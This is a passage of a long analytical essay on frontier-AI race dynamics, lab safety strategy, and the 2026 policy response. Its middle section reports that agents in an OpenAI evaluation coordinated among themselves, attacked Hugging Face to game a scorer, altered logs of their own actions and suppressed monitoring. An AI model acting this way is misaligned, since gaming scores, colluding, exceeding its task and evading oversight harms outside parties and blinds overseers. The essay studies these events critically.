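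The order of events fits Amodei's account but does not prove it. Dubach points out that pressure from regulators could explain why companies adopted similar frameworks. Governments were pressing for them, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. Anthropic may still have helped by giving governments a working example, but then some of the credit belongs to the governments.

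Safety practices that don't threaten a company's competitive position also seem to have spread more easily than those that do. A company can pay for a framework or a filter without falling behind in the race, but the promise to pause could have set it back. OpenAI adopted a stopping rule that applies only at a very late stage, Google DeepMind adopted no fixed duty to stop, and Anthropic withdrew its own general promise because of competition. This pattern fits the 2019 analysis, since companies are less willing to be careful alone when it exposes them to larger losses.

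Companies can copy weaker standards too. GovAI worries that others will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to relax their own commitments. That danger is greater if Anthropic has as much influence as Amodei believes, because rivals would also notice which commitments it drops.

Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the leading company, which has the most influence, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that it still works to some extent for companies that are not leading. Anthropic could therefore stay slightly behind the leader, keeping some influence while putting less pressure on its rivals.

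### Does the benefit exceed the cost?

Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but he doesn't estimate how much the company sped up AI or how much danger it removed. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If the third company is the safety-minded one, its influence would have to cut the industry's total danger by about 46% to bring the chance back to 53%.

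That is a demanding standard, but it applies only if the company adds a competitor. If a less careful company would otherwise have taken its place, there would have been three companies either way, and any improvement in safety would be a gain. It also matters when the company enters. In the main version of Gan's model, a fifth company doesn't speed up the race, because the first four are already going as fast as they can. But the total risk still rises if each company brings its own source of danger.

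Copied safety methods may also reduce risk by less than they first appear to. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive at every company would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their original speed. But they then have less reason to hold back, so they speed up, and the risk settles at 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

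Better evidence could come from the companies. Anthropic could publish how many recruits named a particular practice as a reason for joining and when rivals adopted it, which would test Amodei's account of recruitment. Internal emails like those that emerged from Musk's lawsuit could show whether rivals brought releases forward because of Claude, or strengthened their safeguards because of Anthropic. The most convincing examples would be practices that slowed a rival down or reduced its revenue, and that it adopted before any government asked.

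Such examples may matter less than a rule that binds everyone. In Gan's model, requiring all three companies to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, five times the usual share, still leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% under the common speed limit. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the limit would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

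By that measure, the White House Accord is a modest success for the race to the top. It commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Amodei now proposes legislation that includes speed limits. If Anthropic's position at the front of the race helped pass such a law, the company would have a much stronger case that joining was justified.

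## Do early accidents bring caution in time?

Companies that won't slow down on their own might do so after a scare. Defenders of gradual development expect weak AI systems to fail first, visibly and with limited damage, so that companies and governments can tighten their precautions before a stronger system does something much worse. OpenAI's 2023 plan relied partly on this idea.

Suppose AI agents that can break into one company appear 12 months before agents that can shut down a country's power grid. The first break-in helps the world prepare only if someone notices it, the people in charge take it as a sign of worse to come, and they make changes that take effect within those 12 months.

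In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and the following months show how far each step held.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI started an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests how well AI can exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Mistakes in the test's design made some tasks impossible, and many agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

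In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. One agent found a way to leave messages that others could read, and asked for help with its impossible task. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. One agent coordinated much of the work by assigning tasks, and the agents that took these on often delegated parts to others.

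The agents worked out a general way to cheat within hours but did not rely on it, because they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not built that check, so the cheat could have worked. Instead, hundreds of agents tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. On 11 July this search led them to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 took part.

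Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face's own investigation pointed to stealing the answers as the motive, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On both accounts, the agents attacked an outside company for a test score. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the rest of the group could learn from the results.

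The damage was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any of its other customer-facing models, data or applications.

### Did anyone notice?

People noticed this accident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. It was easy to notice because the agents had entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which could investigate for itself. OpenAI would have found it hard to keep the attack private even if it had wanted to.

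Outsiders seem to have learned much less about incidents that stayed inside the company. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

Some warnings also seem to have been ignored before July. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started hacking outside systems. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports a similar charge from the state, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. If these accounts are accurate, they count against the argument. The smallest and earliest signs of trouble should have prompted the response, but it came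 only after an attack on another company.

The attack also came from a test rather than a product. Gradual release reveals little about what agents do inside a developer's own research systems. Developers use their strongest models there first, so the first serious accidents may well happen there.

Later accidents may be harder to see. The agents in July did extensive research on how to change the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two further OpenAI findings that the attorney general cites. In early October the company disclosed that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become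 harder to supervise as they become more capable. A stronger group of agents could therefore do more damage and leave less evidence.

Even this accident is only partly understood. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. The investigators took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

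The investigators also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Still, when companies can choose whether to admit investigators, the investigators have a reason to be gentle, which could weaken the warning the public receives.

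### Did people treat it as a warning?

In the same month as the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By December, 1,386 people had signed it, including Pachocki of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

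There is no good evidence that the statement was a reaction to the attack, though the timing makes it look like one. The statement is dated only "July 2026", OpenAI did not disclose the attack until 21 July, and the text does not mention the attack. Its stated reason is that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. It warns that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, while competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

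The pressure increased in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed the warning. On 12 September Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the call that day, according to Axios' *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (13 September 2026).

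The link to the attack is much clearer here, because Amodei named it as one of his two reasons, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and wrote that a more capable but equally misaligned group could have caused catastrophic damage. He also rejected the view that the attack was one company's failure. Anthropic and others had experienced similar but less severe incidents, and he thought every leading developer should act as if this attack had happened to it.

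The attack probably strengthened and sped up a change in mood that was already under way. Martin says it alarmed leading people in the industry because the agents had organised themselves, escaped a contained environment and concealed what they were doing. But he also mentions an Anthropic report on attempts to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, and the growing number of people who use AI and can see how powerful it is. Many of those who wanted to slow down in September had also signed a statement asking for the means to do so. If they signed in July, their position changed less than the headlines suggested.

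President Trump, who had the most power to impose a slowdown, did not share the executives' view and had not concluded from the attack that one was needed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). That remark was about AI risk in general, however, and two weeks later he signed a safety agreement.

This disagreement points to a difficulty in the argument, which needs an accident small enough to recover from but alarming enough to make people change course. The July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and Amodei acknowledges that this makes it easy to dismiss. People who already feared losing control of AI saw it as a rehearsal for a disaster, but others could see it as a badly isolated test in which one company lost a few datasets. A larger accident would be harder to dismiss that way,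 but nobody can ensure that the next one will be both alarming enough and recoverable.

### What the White House Accord requires

The US government had begun working with AI companies on safety before Amodei's essay. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in early August and produced a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. She describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about regulation, so it is weak evidence that the government was responding to the attack.

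The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is better evidence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, but no Chinese developer took part.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should establish when they train and deploy advanced models:

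- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same controls.
- **An independent committee of the company's board** that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

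One clause of the agreement closely matches what had happened in July. It requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had already disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

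The clause's goal is right, but the companies were already trying to achieve it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the recommended practices and that leading developers already had controls against cyberattacks. OpenAI had a control meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents bypassed it.

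The audit and board requirements could help further. If OpenAI's executives ignored internal warnings, an outside auditor reporting directly to independent directors would have given those warnings another route to the board. This works only if the directors act. OpenAI already had a safety committee that could halt a model's release, but the July attack happened during a test, when there was no release to halt.

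The Accord has no legal force. It sets no deadline for appointing an auditor or a committee, no penalty for failing to do so and no limit on how fast AI may advance. The auditors report to the company's own board, not to a regulator. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord could lead to something firmer, since it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

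### California's lawsuit

State officials went further than the federal government. A group of attorneys general saw the attack as a failure to test AI responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI the day after the Accord. On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it.

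Bonta's first main claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would violate California's Unfair Competition Law. The second is that developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, a legal category for interference with rights a community shares. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. It also said that since the attack it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

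California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000, which is very little for a company that was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

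The court orders he is seeking matter more because they could force OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models, which the Accord cannot do. But they would bind only OpenAI, and only if California wins or the company settles.

Lawsuits like this one could also make later accidents harder to discover. Part of the case against OpenAI rests on what it told investigators and published about its own failures, and other developers may conclude that it is safer to write less down. The Accord does not require companies to report every serious incident. Such a requirement would reduce the problem, because a company could then be penalized for staying silent.

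### Was the response fast enough?

The table shows how long each step took.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents begin to attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 46 |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and three rival leaders agree | 63 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 80 |
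| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

Someone who thinks the warning worked can point to the first two months. In 63 days, the heads of four competing companies went from racing one another to publicly supporting a slowdown. OpenAI paused development in July, let outside investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and later opened its safeguards to a pilot group of evaluators. Altman also said OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI gave something up by taking these steps, and it probably would not have taken all of them if its agents had behaved well.

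Someone who thinks it failed can point to what the companies kept doing. Basu reports that on the day Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI introduced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. It was also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models. The federal government had passed no new rules. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

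The second reading fits the original argument better. Early accidents are supposed to make development safer in time, but so far this one has changed what the leaders say and how closely outsiders can look more than it has changed the pace of development. The first reading would be much more convincing if the companies' stated support turned into binding rules.

Amodei feared in September that within six to 12 months a group of agents like those in July could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would put the danger between March and September 2027. By 5 December, almost three of those months had passed. A contested lawsuit or a new federal law could easily take longer than the time that remained.

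Faster progress also leaves less time to act on a warning. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, an accident that would have come two years before a catastrophe would come one year before it.

How much companies need to slow down depends partly on why the agents attacked. If the main cause was poor isolation, better test environments might prevent a repeat without any slowdown. OpenAI has mostly announced fixes of this kind, including stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. If training made the agents willing to attack outsiders for a better score, those fixes leave the cause in place, and stronger agents may find a way around them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether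 the developer's remedies would reliably address it. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months, which would use up much of the time Amodei thinks is left.

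## How do developers justify building what they say could cause a catastrophe?

Some of the people building AI think there is at least a one in ten chance that it ends in catastrophe. In September 2025, Amodei told an interviewer there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", Windows Central reported. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him adding that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

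The table lists these figures alongside others. The June estimate comes from a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The estimates by Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, come from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
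| Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilisation collapses |
| Hinton, independent | August 2026 | 10–20% | "Doom", which people define differently |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | AI kills all humans |
| Musk, xAI | No date given | About 20% | "Doom" |

Others have given warnings without a number. Altman told Axios in September that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". That month, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

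The figures are guesses, as Hinton says. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number like 10% sounds scientific although no data support it. She is right about the data, since nobody has built a superintelligence. But developers still have to justify the risk, even without an exact figure. The world has about 8 billion people, so even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

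Developers give four main reasons for building AI anyway.

### Others would build it

Amodei writes that if careful companies did not build AI, people would go without its benefits or AI would end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument has three premises: AGI will arrive whether or not one company takes part, the outcome depends on who builds it, and a careful company improves the outcome by taking part more than it worsens it by speeding up development.

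The first premise is plausible for any single company, because several others are close to the frontier. It is much weaker for all of them together, and it doesn't explain why a company should refuse a joint halt that binds its rivals. Amodei needs further arguments for that, and he offers some when he calls stopping undesirable as well as infeasible.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the second premise. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a careful American company that builds one will get the same result as a careless company anywhere else. They and a co-author restated this position in a September 2026 post named after their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei can reply that they are too confident, because researchers may still find a method and a careful builder would be more likely to use it.

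Even if the first two premises hold, the third depends on a comparison of risks. Suppose one developer's system will decide the outcome. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a less careful developer builds that system, and *c* the risk if the careful company does. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company, by joining the race, builds the system instead of the other developer, and *h* the risk the company adds by speeding everyone up.

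The risk is *r* if the company stays out and (1 − *q*)*r* + *qc* + *h* if it takes part. Taking part therefore lowers the risk only if *q*(*r* − *c*) is greater than *h*. The table uses invented figures to show how much added risk the company could justify.

| Risk with the less careful builder | Risk with the careful builder | Chance of taking its place | Added risk at which the benefit disappears |
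|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 40% | 6 percentage points |
| 30% | 25% | 40% | 2 percentage points |
| 30% | 15% | 10% | 1.5 percentage points |
| 95% | 94% | 40% | 0.4 percentage points |

The last row is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. When every builder is very likely to fail, replacing one with another barely reduces the risk, so even a small speed-up makes things worse. If the company also makes its rivals more careful, as Amodei hopes, the resulting reduction in risk counts in its favour.

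Nobody knows any of the four quantities. The two accident risks depend on alignment methods that do not exist yet. The chance of replacing a less careful builder depends on who would have hired the company's researchers and won its customers. The harm from speed depends on how much sooner the company makes dangerous AI arrive and how much safety work would have been done in the lost time. Amodei said in June that Anthropic lowers the chance of catastrophe more than it raises it. That is the right comparison, but he did not estimate either effect.

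The calculation also assumes that only one system matters. If every developer's system is a separate danger, a new company adds to the risk unless it displaces another or makes the others safer. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 27%. A fourth company with half their individual risk, 5%, would raise the total to about 31%.

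Another fear is that an authoritarian state could use AI to dominate others, even if the AI worked exactly as its makers intended. Who builds the AI would then matter even if all builders were equally good at alignment. But an American company that builds it quickly might not prevent such a state from getting it. Christiano argues that companies should pause research on better methods until they can protect their models and secrets. Otherwise, as Patel summarises his view, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

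Amodei supports controls on chip exports, and Anthropic has cut off access to its models in China. Both measures hinder Chinese developers, but neither would stop someone from stealing the models.

### Stopping would cost cures and prosperity

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He has personal reasons to care about delay, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. The argument is that AI would bring cures sooner than people could find them alone, so delaying it would mean more people die of diseases it could have cured.

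Existing models already provide some benefits. Amodei said in June that Claude had diagnosed a medical problem in his sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him, after several doctors missed it. Patients could still use Claude this way if developers paused training stronger models, so only the further benefits of stronger models count against a pause.

A rough calculation shows how large those benefits would have to be. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that stronger AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then mean 60 million more deaths, but the delay would still save more people than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, as Hubinger suggests, the delay would have to remove about a thirteenth of it.

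Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own estimates a delay of that length would be worthwhile. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, because extinction would prevent them from living.

The argument is much stronger against a permanent ban. On the same generous assumption, and counting only people alive today, a permanent ban would after about 13 years have led to more deaths than a 10% risk of extinction would on average. Someone who values future generations would reach a different answer, but someone who mainly cares about relatives who are ill now has a serious reason to reject a permanent ban.

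Developers also choose which benefits to pursue first. OpenAI, for example, has prioritized AI that can improve itself over AI for mathematical research. Mowshowitz would prefer AI that was worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or, preferably, medical research. A developer building AI mainly to cure diseases would have good reason to agree.

### The danger depends on how people build it

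Before he founded Anthropic, Amodei struggled with whether to work on AI at all. He decided that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

Amodei argues that the risks depend on the choices developers make. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how much researchers can see of its internal workings, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He concludes that good choices can make the risks "very small", and that a careful company can lead the rest of the industry to make similar choices.

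A developer's choices matter, because the same model is more dangerous with no filters and poor security than with good filters and good security. This shows that care reduces the risk, but not that it reduces it enough. To build superintelligence safely, even a careful developer would need an alignment method that no company has found. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

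Amodei answers that developers should slow down to give researchers time to find the missing methods. He also thinks the risk of catastrophe, which he estimates at 10–25%, depends on how people build AI. His estimate may combine a low risk if they build it well with a high risk if they don't. If those risks were 2% and 40%, for example, an overall risk of 20% would mean that people have only about an even chance of building it well.

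On this reading, the estimate is a reason to change how the industry works, but is not enough by itself to condemn a careful company. Such a company still cannot claim that its own risk is 2% just because it intends to be careful. It also needs methods that work and enough time to use them, and by entering the race it may leave everyone with less time.

### Strong AI is needed for defence

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, so agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. An agent trained to do harm could also go beyond its instructions and do more harm than its trainer wanted. AI may help people create new dangers too, such as engineered pathogens. He concludes that people will need powerful, aligned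 AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new forms of protection.

Anthropic's first Mythos model is an example of how this could work. According to Amodei, by June it had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and thousands more inside private companies. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public at the time, so defenders could start repairing the flaws before attackers had the same tool.

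The example depended on withholding a strong model as well as on building one. The protection comes from the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting it. If attackers are seven months behind and a water company needs nine months to repair its control systems, the company is exposed for two months. A stronger model that finds more flaws gives the company more to repair. The model helps only if it also speeds up the repairs, which people still have to test and install on old equipment.

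Pachocki's argument also requires the defensive AI to be aligned, and he admits that no lab has solved alignment well enough. A misaligned system with access to the security systems of every power station could be more dangerous than the attackers it was meant to stop.

A developer can reply that attackers will keep improving, so defenders with last year's model will fall behind. That is true if other developers continue at full speed, so the defence argument partly depends on the first argument. If the leading developers all slowed down, attackers who copied or rented their models would also improve more slowly. Pachocki does not use the need for defence to reject a slowdown, and he warns that developers "must not let that become an excuse for recklessness".

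The argument is therefore strongest for using the best existing models to repair critical systems now, and much weaker for training the next model as quickly as possible.

### Would Anthropic stop?

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This fits the earlier comparison, because *r* and *c* are equal if no developer can make AI safe. A careful company then gains nothing by replacing a careless one, and does harm if it speeds anyone up.

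Almost no evidence could show that safe AI is impossible, because if ten alignment methods fail, the eleventh might still work. Hubinger can think that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence and keep working there, because the lack of a plan does not prove that no plan is possible. Anthropic could therefore still believe that safe AI is possible when it trains an unsafe one.

A more useful condition would be based on whether researchers will have a safe method by the time they need it. Several results could count as evidence that they won't. A new model might hide planted faults from every monitor the company has. Each generation might be harder to monitor than the last. Or researchers might try for a year to remove a model's tendency to attack outsiders for a higher score, and fail. Anthropic could list such results in advance, set a date for reviewing them, and let its embedded evaluators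 decide whether they had occurred.

The "we" in Amodei's promise is currently the company, whose leaders would lose a great deal by stopping. The Long-Term Benefit Trust might eventually be able to use its power over the board to replace leaders who refused to stop, but the promise doesn't specify a threshold for it to enforce. When Coxon resigned, The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) noted that Anthropic had withdrawn a more specific promise to pause, which is a reason to give this vaguer one less weight.

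OpenAI has made a similar promise. Pachocki wrote that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is needed. It paused briefly after incidents in July and September, but those pauses do not show what it would do if stopping meant losing its place among the leading developers.

### Gambling with other people's lives

Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He objected both to the level of risk and to who was deciding to take it. In Stanciuc's summary, he argued that companies should not be deciding alone to develop AI this powerful.

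This objection about consent is separate from the objection about risk, because public consent would not make building AI any safer. A surgeon may recommend an operation that kills one patient in ten when the disease would kill more, but still needs the patient's agreement to operate. Similarly, the arguments from cures and defence might show that building AI is a good bet without showing that a company may take that bet on everyone's behalf.

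Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Better information would help, but people still could not opt out of an AI catastrophe the way an investor who dislikes the risks can decline to buy the shares.

Amodei accepts much of this. In a television interview in November 2025, he argued that a few AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" (Rogelberg, 2025, *I'm deeply uncomfortable*). In September 2026 he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), notes that Amodei then published a plan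 to keep building.

There are two good replies to the demand for consent. First, nobody can ask 8 billion people individually, and nobody did so for coal power or cars. Second, a decision to stop would also affect people who never agreed to it, including patients waiting for a cure. Both are reasons to think the decision belongs to elected governments, which can weigh these interests and which voters can remove.

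Governments have not clearly made that decision. In September Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Associated Press, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). If Congress openly debated such a bill and rejected it, the companies could claim much more public permission than they have now. But that permission would come only from Americans, while the danger extends to everyone.

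Amodei's own proposals would let lawmakers require tests, audits and outside evaluators, and limit the speed of development. This would give the public real influence over how companies build AI. It would not give the public a say in whether companies should build superintelligence at all, which is also part of Coxon's objection.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Some critics do not believe the companies mean what they say. They suspect the warnings are advertising, an attempt to win favourable rules, or cover for making money.

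According to the advertising theory, warnings of catastrophe promote AI products, because a product capable of ending the world must be very powerful. Some sceptics thought Coxon's resignation was staged to promote Anthropic before it sold shares. The State of AI, a website, accepts that talk of doom has been good for the company but says the theory doesn't fit the details of his case. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. He also accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry, which would be an unusual way to promote the company.

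Amodei was also researching AI's risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, so he is unlikely to have invented the concern to sell Claude. He could still use a sincere concern to sell it.

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape rules to suit themselves. For example, if a safety rule cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic could easily pay, but a small competitor might have to close. Anthropic would then gain from a rule that it claimed was a burden. Amodei had already angrily denied in mid-2025 that he was trying to control the industry (Fortune, 2025).

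The best way to test this charge is to look at whom the rules Anthropic supports would restrict. Rules on outside evaluators and speed limits for the most advanced developers would mainly restrict Anthropic and its largest rivals. But a speed limit could also protect a company already ahead by making it harder for others to catch up. Legislators can reduce that danger by exempting small developers and by letting companies that are behind move faster than the leaders.

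The charge that developers are motivated by profit is the hardest to dismiss. Anthropic went public on 19 November, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. The company presented the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). The money could pay for safety research, but the sale also gives the company many more owners who want its revenue to grow.

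The filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while rival SpaceX's filing devoted 38 of more than 250. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a thorough list helps protect a company if shareholders sue after a loss.

OpenAI, by contrast, decided not to go public in 2026, for what Altman said were safety reasons. Waiting spared it some pressure from public shareholders during a dangerous period, so the decision is better evidence of caution than a warning in a prospectus. But AI shares were falling that autumn, which also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, and it was still seeking money from private investors.

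Sacrifices are better evidence of motives than share sales are. Amodei says that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially, and that cutting off China cost it several hundred million dollars, then a significant part of its revenue. Anthropic would probably not have done either if it cared only about profit. But outsiders mostly have to take his word for the size of the losses, and a reputation for caution also attracts customers and staff.

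Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives become extremely rich. She could be right even if the executives believe their own warnings and the danger is real.

Developers' motives don't determine whether their arguments are sound. A company can profit from people's fear of a danger that is real. Hinton and Christiano would still have their own reasons to worry even if Amodei were completely cynical. And however sincere he is, Anthropic could be adding more risk by moving fast than it removes by being careful.

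Motives matter more when outsiders have to rely on a company's judgement. Anyone can check the logic of *q*(*r* − *c*) > *h*, but Anthropic's leaders know far more than the public about how their releases affect rivals and how well their safety methods work. People with a large stake in continuing may honestly overestimate the good their company does and underestimate the harm. Evaluators who could see the same evidence and owned no shares in the company would give a more credible estimate.

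## How much time would the proposed slowdowns gain?

Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 together lay out a staged plan for slowing down, which he calls pacing, to gain the extra year or two he wants for alignment. Companies would keep training better models but take long enough to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

### What Amodei asks for and what Anthropic does

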